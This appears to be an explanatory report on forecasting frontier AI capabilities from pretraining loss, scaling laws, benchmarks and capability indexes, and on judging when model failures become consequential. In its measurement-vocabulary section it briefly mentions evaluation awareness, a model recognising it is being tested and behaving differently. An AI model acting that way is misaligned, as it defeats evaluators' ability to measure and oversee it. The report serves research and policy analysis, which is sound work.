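# Forecasting the Capabilities of Next-Generation Frontier Models and Judging When Their Failures Become Consequential

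## The forecasting problem and the terms it uses

Capability forecasting means predicting what an AI model will be able to do before anyone has finished building or testing it. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers use these forecasts to decide which safeguards to have ready, and outsiders use them to judge whether the developers' plans are good enough. Both groups also have to judge when a model's mistakes and misbehaviour go from being a nuisance to doing serious damage, which depends on both how capable the model is and what people have connected it to.

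### How a model gets its abilities

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the network predict each piece of an enormous body of text and other data from the pieces before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. The weights come to encode whatever helps prediction, including skills in chemistry and programming that nobody wrote in by hand. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces. Developers usually track pretraining by its loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, meaning text kept out of the training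 data.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer gives the model tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of checks, and rewards success, so that the weights shift towards the behaviour that produced it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Kaplan adds that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning.

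Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have missed most of what was new about o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) claims that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from stages after pretraining, and that pretraining started to improve again only with GPT-5.3. The stage that drives progress can therefore change within a few years, and a forecasting method based on one stage can become unreliable without warning.

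When a model is deployed, the developer or a customer connects it to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web or hand work to other models, and may also give it more computing time to reason before it answers. The weights don't change, but the resulting system can finish tasks that the model alone could not. A model set up to act over many steps with little supervision is called an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains had come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from extra computing power when the model is used.

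A developer therefore knows a model's abilities only in part before training and testing it. The developer chooses the amount of computing power and can predict the loss fairly well, but predicting abilities from the loss is much harder. When OpenAI published its losses, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. This is an exaggeration, but Bengio and colleagues agree that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading developers, warns that an early-stage model's test scores may reveal little until the developer has fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further for particular uses. Even for a finished model, Bengio and colleagues find that results from tests before release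 do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

### Three questions under one name

"What will the next models be able to do?" can mean several things. A developer with a training run under way wants to know about that model. An official drafting a rule for 2028 cares about the best model anyone will have by then. An investor, or a regulator considering a cap on computing power, wants to know what a model trained on a given budget will be able to do.

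An early 2025 forecast by the research institute Epoch AI shows how far apart the answers can be. The leading models of the time had been trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Epoch AI expected the next generation to use at least ten times more. It also assumed that better methods were doubling the efficiency of training every five months. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the extra computing power was worth about 17 months of progress in methods (3.3 × 5).

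A model then in training would therefore represent a jump worth about 17 months of efficiency progress. The best model at the end of 2025, ten months later, would also benefit from methods discovered in the meantime, bringing the total to 27 months. A developer who still had only a GPT-4-sized budget at the end of 2025 would gain just those ten months of progress, or two doublings, so the same money would go four times as far. The five-month doubling was at the high end of Epoch AI's own estimates. If efficiency doubled every ten months instead, the tenfold increase would be worth 33 months of the slower progress, but the fixed budget would go only twice as far.

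The answers also differ in whose skill they depend on. Grok 3, from xAI, was the first model of the new generation. It used about ten times as much computing power as the best rival models but was only somewhat better, which Epoch AI attributed to xAI's less efficient methods. A forecast for a given computing budget therefore needs to specify the developer. A forecast for a given date depends less on any one developer's skill, because it comes true if any developer reaches the predicted capability by then.

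Researchers have built separate methods for these questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the budget question by estimating the test accuracy that a given amount of pretraining compute can reach with current post-training practice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses dates by extending a line through the models that were the best in the world when they were released. This line is a poor guide to any particular model because it leaves out every release that didn't take the lead.

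### The vocabulary of measurement

Much of the evidence about ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with one another and over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. That maximum may be below 100%. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, for years a standard exam of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

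A model's score depends on its ability and on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and further training to bring out its best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, so it helps to know which level a single predicted score assumes. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is a different source of error because it can change how the model behaves.

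A capability index is a single number estimated from a model's scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes the ECI, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158. The scale is arbitrary and has no natural zero, so a score means little unless compared with another model's.

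A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes itself. People often misread the horizon as the time the model spends working. The doubling time is how long the horizon, or any other measured quantity, takes to double.

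Researchers check whether a forecasting method is trustworthy by running a backtest, in which they fit the method to older data and score it on newer data. The newer data is necessary because a curve's close fit to the points used to draw it doesn't show that it can predict others.

### When an error stops being harmless

The same error can be harmless in a model that only answers questions and serious in one that acts for days with access to real systems. Suppose an online shop asks a model for a database command to delete customer records more than seven years old, and the model reverses the comparison, so the command deletes the newer records instead. If the model only answers questions, an employee reads the command and either spots the mistake or loses ten minutes discovering it on a test copy of the database. If the model has direct access to the live database and a list of tasks for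 the weekend, it deletes the records on Friday evening. That night the backup program overwrites the last good backup with the damaged database, and by Monday the shop has billed the wrong people and cannot tell who has paid.

The two models would get identical scores on any benchmark, but they differ in what they can access, how much time passes before a person checks their work, and whether anyone can undo the damage. More generally, Bengio and colleagues note that agents carry heightened risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

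Leading AI companies already give models access to live systems in ordinary work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the live problem with little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. It would have had the same access to the cluster if its diagnosis had been wrong.

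The risk of a serious mistake also depends on the length of the job, and longer jobs can more than offset improvements in reliability. Suppose an agent makes an irreversible mistake once in 10,000 actions, each independent of the rest. Over a job of 2,000 actions, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. Its successor makes half as many mistakes, so its owners trust it with jobs ten times as long. The chance per job is now 1 − 0.99995²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real agents sometimes notice and repair their errors, and real errors tend to cluster. But a better model can cause more trouble than a worse one if people respond to its quality by giving it more to do.

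A consequential failure is a model error or misbehaviour whose harm, by a stated criterion, is large, is hard to reverse or spreads beyond the task. The criterion has to be stated first, because otherwise people discussing an incident end up arguing about what "consequential" means. Such criteria often include a severity threshold, which is the amount or kind of harm above which a law or policy treats an outcome as serious or catastrophic. Laws and companies set different thresholds.

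A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it must strengthen its safeguards or halt. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people with only basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because thresholds are defined by ability rather than outcomes, a model can pass one and never hurt anyone, while the shop's model could ruin a business far below every threshold its developer had written down. Tests are imprecise and models keep improving between them, so a developer may act some distance below the threshold. This distance is called the safety buffer.

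Adding up harm is also difficult because harms from AI failures may have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. In that case, data on a thousand small mishaps would be little help in estimating the average harm. Worry about extreme cases is one reason some people propose pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance. Pachocki and Kaplan both published their companies' loss figures as contributions to the debate over pacing.

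### Who makes the forecasts, and what they can see

Developers know the most about unreleased models, but each knows the loss, computing power, training methods and behaviour of only its own. They also have reasons not to publish this information. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors where the company stands, and Kaplan writes that labs rarely share such data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the November 2026 release covered 13 models, all measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase.

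Independent evaluators see what developers agree to show them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, is the best placed of these evaluators. Its *Progress Report* (2026) records access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Later that year, METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, but the companies it assesses give it access and free use of models.

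METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers must take much of the reasoning on trust. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations who had seen it remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic has since announced, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

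Research institutes such as Epoch AI, along with academics and independent analysts, work mainly from published scores and estimates of what companies don't publish. They can compare all developers on one scale, which no developer can do from its own records, but they lack some of the data they need. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no estimate of training computation for 19 of 27 closed systems (those whose weights the developer keeps private), including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven systems had both a computation estimate and a time horizon from METR. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates from Anthropic's overall supply of computing power that training its Mythos model took around 10²⁷ operations, but found no reliable estimates for recent models to check this figure against.

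Forecasting groups ask experts and experienced forecasters how likely an event is by a given date, and can score the answers once that date has passed. Their participants mostly see the same information as the public. Governments could see more because only they can require disclosure by law, but Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Much of what governments share is synthesis, such as the report Bengio and colleagues wrote for them. It includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its evidence stops at December 2025, which is old for this field.

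The natural order for any forecaster is to start with training loss and computing power, which are available earliest, and then use benchmark scores, capability indexes, the length of tasks that models complete, and expert judgment. The forecaster then corrects the result for what the tests miss, sets a criterion for consequential failure, and estimates total harm, allowing for rare disasters. Both the criterion and the estimate need checking against the incidents of 2026. A limit on development or release has a sound basis only after all these steps.

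## Forecasting from training loss and compute

A developer can predict a new model's pretraining loss long before it can test the model on real tasks. To measure this loss, researchers record the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one) at each position in held-out text. They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. This average is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity.

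*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate loss and perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.20 after "I", then "like" 0.50 and "chocolate" 0.10. The negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is the loss, 1.54. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 4.6, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. If a better model raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.40, the loss falls to 1.07 and the perplexity to 2.9.

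A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because a program can store the text in fewer bits by giving shorter codes to the tokens the model rates as more likely. Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent and regards progress in compression as the key to understanding progress in AI. A loss of 0.90, about what GPT-4o has on OpenAI's test text, corresponds to 1.3 bits per token.

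### From small runs to a large one

Developers can predict the loss because it falls along a regular curve as they scale up training. The usual formula is:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these losses are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. A developer has to estimate all five constants from experiments.

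The formula above grew out of two papers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data and computing power increased, in some cases across seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to put most of any extra computing power into larger models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, fitted the formula and concluded that model size and data should grow together. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and had been trained with about the same computing power on much less data.

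Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or 1.937. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with ten times the computing power could multiply both N and D by about 3.2. That would lower the loss to 1.865. Another tenfold increase would lower it only to 1.814, because the two penalties would already be smaller.

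If a developer always scales model size and data in proportion, compute alone is enough to predict the loss, and the forecast needs only a few small runs instead of hundreds. Suppose three small runs use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute and reach losses of 3.00, 2.40 and 2.04. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 0.60 and the second by 0.36, which is 60% as much. If that ratio holds, two more hundredfold increases will lower the loss by 0.216 and 0.130, so a run 10,000 times larger than the biggest of the three should end near 1.69. With unlimited further increases at the same ratio, the loss would approach a floor of 1.50, which is the estimate of E.

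This sort of extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the third run's loss had been 2.05, perhaps because of an unlucky random start, the same arithmetic would have given 1.73 for the large run, so an error of 0.01 would have become one of more than 0.03. Published fits have the same weakness. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, refitted the formula and got 1.82 for E instead of 1.69. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's size and data, their constants give a loss of 1.89, while the original constants give 1.81.

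The method works very well, though, when it is done carefully. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and it closely matched GPT-4's final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The small models used the same methods as GPT-4, which matters because changing the architecture or data also changes the curve's constants. A developer that makes such a change has to train a new set of small models before it can forecast again.

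### The break of 2026

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published loss figures for 13 base models (models after pretraining only), going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out internal code. Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. The loss then fell substantially between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model had a lower loss still.

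Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures, excluding the internal model, and placed the bend at the date that best fit the data. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This ratio is less certain than it looks, because the steeper line is based on only about nine months of releases. METR estimates the ratio at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

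Loss falls about seven times as fast on the new slope as on the old one, so their forecasts diverge quickly. From an illustrative starting loss of 0.80, the old slope gives 0.778 after twelve months and the new one gives 0.644. Perplexity falls from 2.23 to 2.18 on the old slope and to 1.90 on the new one.

Even a forecaster who accepts the break must still estimate how much steeper the new slope is. If the old slope is 0.022, a new slope four times as steep gives a loss of 0.712 after a year, and one ten times as steep gives 0.580. The gap between these is about as large as the earlier gap between the forecasts from the old and new slopes.

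Forecasters also can't extend the steep line very far. It would take the loss from 0.80 to zero in about five years, but the true floor, E, is somewhere above zero. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a passage in which Kaplan notes that nobody knows the theoretical or practical minimum. A straight line is reasonable for forecasting the next model or two, but forecasting further ahead requires knowing why the slope changed.

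### Why the loss began to fall faster

One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki says OpenAI's models help turn an idea into something that works, with suggestions the human researchers had not seen, but do not yet come up with the top-level ideas or drive a research programme. Pachocki also thinks the coming months could bring many advances in pretraining. If AI assistance caused the break, the new slope should hold or steepen, since each model would help build the next.

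The timing fits this account poorly. The largest training runs take three or four months, and researchers have to develop and test their methods before a run starts. Much of the work behind a model that appeared in February or March 2026 must therefore date from 2025 or earlier, when AI agents were much weaker. AI assistance more plausibly caused the later part of the fall than the bend.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Meanwhile OpenAI had built up computing power that its pretraining runs were not yet using. Once it had fixed its problems, it could apply the delayed research and the spare computing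 power together. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, which leaves room for another full-scale run or for several that overlapped. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

If 2026 was mostly a year of catching up, the long-run average is a better guide to future loss than either slope. The loss fell by about 0.07 on the old slope between late 2022 and February 2026, then by another 0.12 in nine months on the new one. That averages about 0.047 a year over the four years, and at that rate a model at 0.80 would have a successor at about 0.753 a year later. The surge could still continue for a while if OpenAI has not yet used up its spare computing power.

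The break could also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that OpenAI's chart does not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o another. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one cuts it into 900, and two models, one using each tokenizer, predict the file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. The loss per token is 0.90 with the old tokenizer and 1.00 with the new one. This difference of 0.10 comes entirely from the tokenizers, but it is larger than four years of progress at the old slope.

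But this change came in 2024, too early to cause a bend in 2026 by itself. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and generally produces fewer tokens, so an uncorrected switch would have raised the loss in 2024 and hidden some real progress. That would make the early line too flat and the ratio of seven too high, but the fall since February 2026 would still be real.

OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small, but much of the resulting error cancels out in comparisons between models because all of them are tested on the same sample. The sample may, however, favour the newer models. The philosopher Toby Ord, who suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact, objects that the chart measures loss on code, and that developers have focused more on code when training recent models. A model could improve on this text without improving as much on everything else.

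Some evidence goes against Ord's objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only material from after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the relation between loss and ability was nearly the same whichever set was used. However, the correlation was weaker for some individual datasets, and OpenAI's internal code is a single source, so loss on it may also correlate less strongly with loss on other text. A related problem is that researchers commonly report one perplexity for held-out text that mixes many kinds of language, so *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 546 separate domains of text.

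OpenAI could easily rule out most of the measurement problems. It could report the loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and repeat the measurement on larger and more varied samples written after all the models' training data ends. If the bend is still there, OpenAI could then publish each model's training compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of time. If the 2026 models continue the old curve further to the right, the progress came from more compute. If they lie well below the curve, OpenAI's methods or data got better.

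That still would not show who improved the methods. For that, outsiders would need OpenAI's records of when its researchers first had each important idea, when the idea first worked in a small run, and what AI systems contributed at each step. OpenAI could also train small models with its 2024 and 2026 methods, using equal computing power, to measure how much the accumulated research helped. Without such evidence, outsiders can only wait for the next few models. A return to a gentler slope during 2027 would favour gw's explanation, though a shortage of computing power could also slow an AI-driven surge.

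### Anthropic's curve and the role of methods

A second company's record helps because all the leading developers had AI assistance, but only OpenAI lost those two years. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

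This pattern is roughly what one would expect if both companies sped up somewhat and OpenAI also had a backlog to clear. The evidence is weak, though, because the companies measured their losses on different datasets. The levels aren't directly comparable, and equal falls in the two series may not mean the same thing, so only the shapes of the curves are informative.

Kaplan also says that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from better algorithms, which make better use of a given amount of computing power. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have typically overestimated the models' training compute. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms.

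Forecasts based on computing power alone can misjudge how much progress came from better methods. Suppose an outsider believes that a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train when it took 10²⁶. The outsider then credits computing power with a factor of three that came from better methods. If chips later run short, the outsider predicts a slowdown, but the developer keeps improving its models. The outsider can also predict too much progress if methods stop improving while data centres keep growing. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Kaplan lists the drawbacks of loss but still considers it a far better measure of capability than total training compute.

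"Algorithmic progress" also includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold, or a little under a doubling every year.

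Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's 10²⁶, and the balance may well be different at the frontier. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have spare capacity. They also think the main value of better designs was to make huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A small experiment would not show most of that benefit.

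Patel and Han did not use loss to compare their models because a model does better on test text that resembles its training text. Loss on a fixed dataset is therefore not a fair way to compare models trained on different data. OpenAI's chart spans four years in which its training data surely changed a great deal. If better data accounted for much of its progress, some of the fall in loss may come from the training data becoming more similar to OpenAI's code.

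### Equal loss, unequal ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss is not enough to predict what the finished model will be able to do. Lorica compares GPT-4o and o3, which have AECI scores of 127 and 149. Their losses are almost the same, at about 0.904 and 0.902. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, which is below o3.

If a forecaster in early 2025 had known the losses of all three models but the scores of only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, they would have seen loss fall by 0.028 and the score rise by ten points between those two. At that rate, o3's loss, which was 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, implied a gain of less than one point and a score of about 128. o3's actual score was 21 points higher. Kaplan describes a broader pattern in another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on Epoch AI's index, ECI,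 with almost no change in loss.

Loss and measured capability have started improving faster at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, observes that the frontier's rate of progress on ECI about doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that the acceleration came from OpenAI. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. When OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in 2026, neither ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend, as Techkoll reports. A forecaster relying on loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration and might have inferred one in 2026 that the benchmarks didn't show.

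METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich have suggested why the measures disagree. The loss reflects how well a model predicts one token at a time. On a benchmark, a model can usually write out many tokens of reasoning before it answers, and some models benefit from this more than others. A developer can therefore raise scores by improving how a model uses those extra tokens, even if the loss barely changes. The balance between predicting tokens and using extra ones has varied over time across OpenAI's models. If the loss improved faster in 2026 while the use of extra tokens improved more slowly, their combined effect could have grown at a steady rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

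Ivanov estimated how much models improve for reasons other than a lower loss. The analysis covered 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and the loss of its base model, which together explained 90% of the variation. Among models with equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their improvement came from something other than a lower loss.

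A forecaster can use this result to correct a prediction based on loss. If a developer expects its base model a year from now to have the same loss as its last one, the finished model should still score about seven points higher. Any fall in loss would add to that. But Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, and o3 is a reason for caution. It scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o after about a year of nearly constant loss, though on a somewhat different index. Reinforcement learning at scale was new at the time, and a fixed yearly correction doesn't account for gains from new methods.

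An index score is an average over many abilities. Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss is about individual abilities, and safety decisions usually depend on those. For example, a developer needs to know whether a model can break into a protected computer network, and can't determine that from a loss of 0.75.

Specific abilities are hard to predict from the loss for two reasons. The first is that on long tasks, gradual improvement at each step leads to a sudden rise in success. If a task takes 50 steps and the model must get every one right, a model that is right 90% of the time at each step finishes 0.5% of its attempts. At 95% it finishes about 8%, and at 99% about 61%. Someone who tested only the first two models could conclude that the task was out of reach. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which makes the rise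 in success less steep but no easier to predict.

The loss also weights every token equally, although a few tokens may determine whether an answer is useful. Suppose one token in every thousand is decisive, such as the choice of method in a proof, and a new model raises the probability of getting it right from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.004, which is about two months of progress at OpenAI's old slope and about nine days at the new one. Slightly better guesses about punctuation and variable names could produce the same fall.

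Yudkowsky's claim has at least one partial exception. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how it would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Its researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how smaller models had performed. They extrapolated the success rate for each group from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

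This worked because the small models could already solve some of the problems, which provided a trend to extend. The 15 hardest problems provided too little data to establish one. Trends can also mislead. The same report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at the task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the trend would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail, and even an exact forecast of its loss would not have predicted the reversal.

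## Extrapolating benchmark scores and combined capability indexes

Benchmark scores measure ability more directly than loss does, because they are based on success at actual tasks. Outsiders can also collect them without a developer's help. But they are awkward to extrapolate, because a score can't go above 100% and rarely rises at a steady rate.

### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. A weak model fails nearly all the tasks, and a slightly better one gains few points because most are still too hard for it. Scores climb fastest once models reach the level of the typical task. They climb slowly again near the top, where the only tasks left are the hardest ones and any with a wrong answer key. A graph of scores against time or computing power therefore tends to look like a stretched S. On a test with four options per question, the S starts at about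 25%, which a model can get by guessing.

Forecasters usually describe this shape with the logistic function, or sigmoid:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

An x of 0 gives a score of 50%, an x of 2 gives 88% and an x of −2 gives 12%. If x grows steadily, the score follows an S-shaped curve. A forecaster converts each past score p into x with the inverse formula, x = ln(p / (1 − p)), extends a straight line through the results and converts the projected values back into scores.

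The line is least reliable when all the scores so far are low. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the best model solved one of them last year and two this year. Then x has risen from −4.60 to −3.89, and at that pace the best model will reach 50% in about five and a half years. If this year's model had solved three tasks, the forecast would be about three years. A single task, which might be a lucky guess, moves the forecast by more than two years. One task matters much less in the middle of the curve. If the score rises from 40% to 50% in a year, the best model will reach 90% in 5.4 years at that pace, and if it rises to 51%, in 4.8 years.

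A cautious forecaster who waits until scores reach 10% or 20% before trusting the curve has less time to act on the forecast, because scores are already rising steeply by then.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper worried people who hoped for advance warning of dangerous abilities.

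Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring rules. An arithmetic test that requires an exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise in scores became smooth.

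Later work didn't fully support either side. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly, because a score also depends on how much probability the model assigns to each wrong option. In the same year, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under smooth scoring rules. Partial credit is still worth recording because it can show progress while the official score stays at zero. But someone who needs a program needs all of it to work, so forecasters have to predict when partial success will become complete.

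### Forecasting a score from dates and computing power

In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compared six methods of forecasting a model's benchmark score from either its release date or its training compute. The two one-step methods predicted the score directly. The four two-step methods first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score. The general measure was either the model's Elo rating, which comes from people choosing between two models' answers, or a combined score from several benchmarks.

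"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark scores from that rating, a method chosen after a backtest on 38 models. It applies the method to SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software; Cybench, a set of hacking challenges; and RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning. It forecasts that at the beginning of 2026, models will score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation.

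The high forecast was roughly six points above the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was about the best score at the time. The low forecast was 20 points below the roughly 74% that the same model scored with a minimal setup, which gave it little more than a command line. Pimpale and colleagues had expected elaborate tools and prompts to add 33 points, but for this model they added about seven. Developers had by then trained their models to work as agents, which probably made up for much of the missing tools and prompts. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer. The other two forecasts are harder to grade fairly because testers have allowed models different numbers of attempts and amounts of time.

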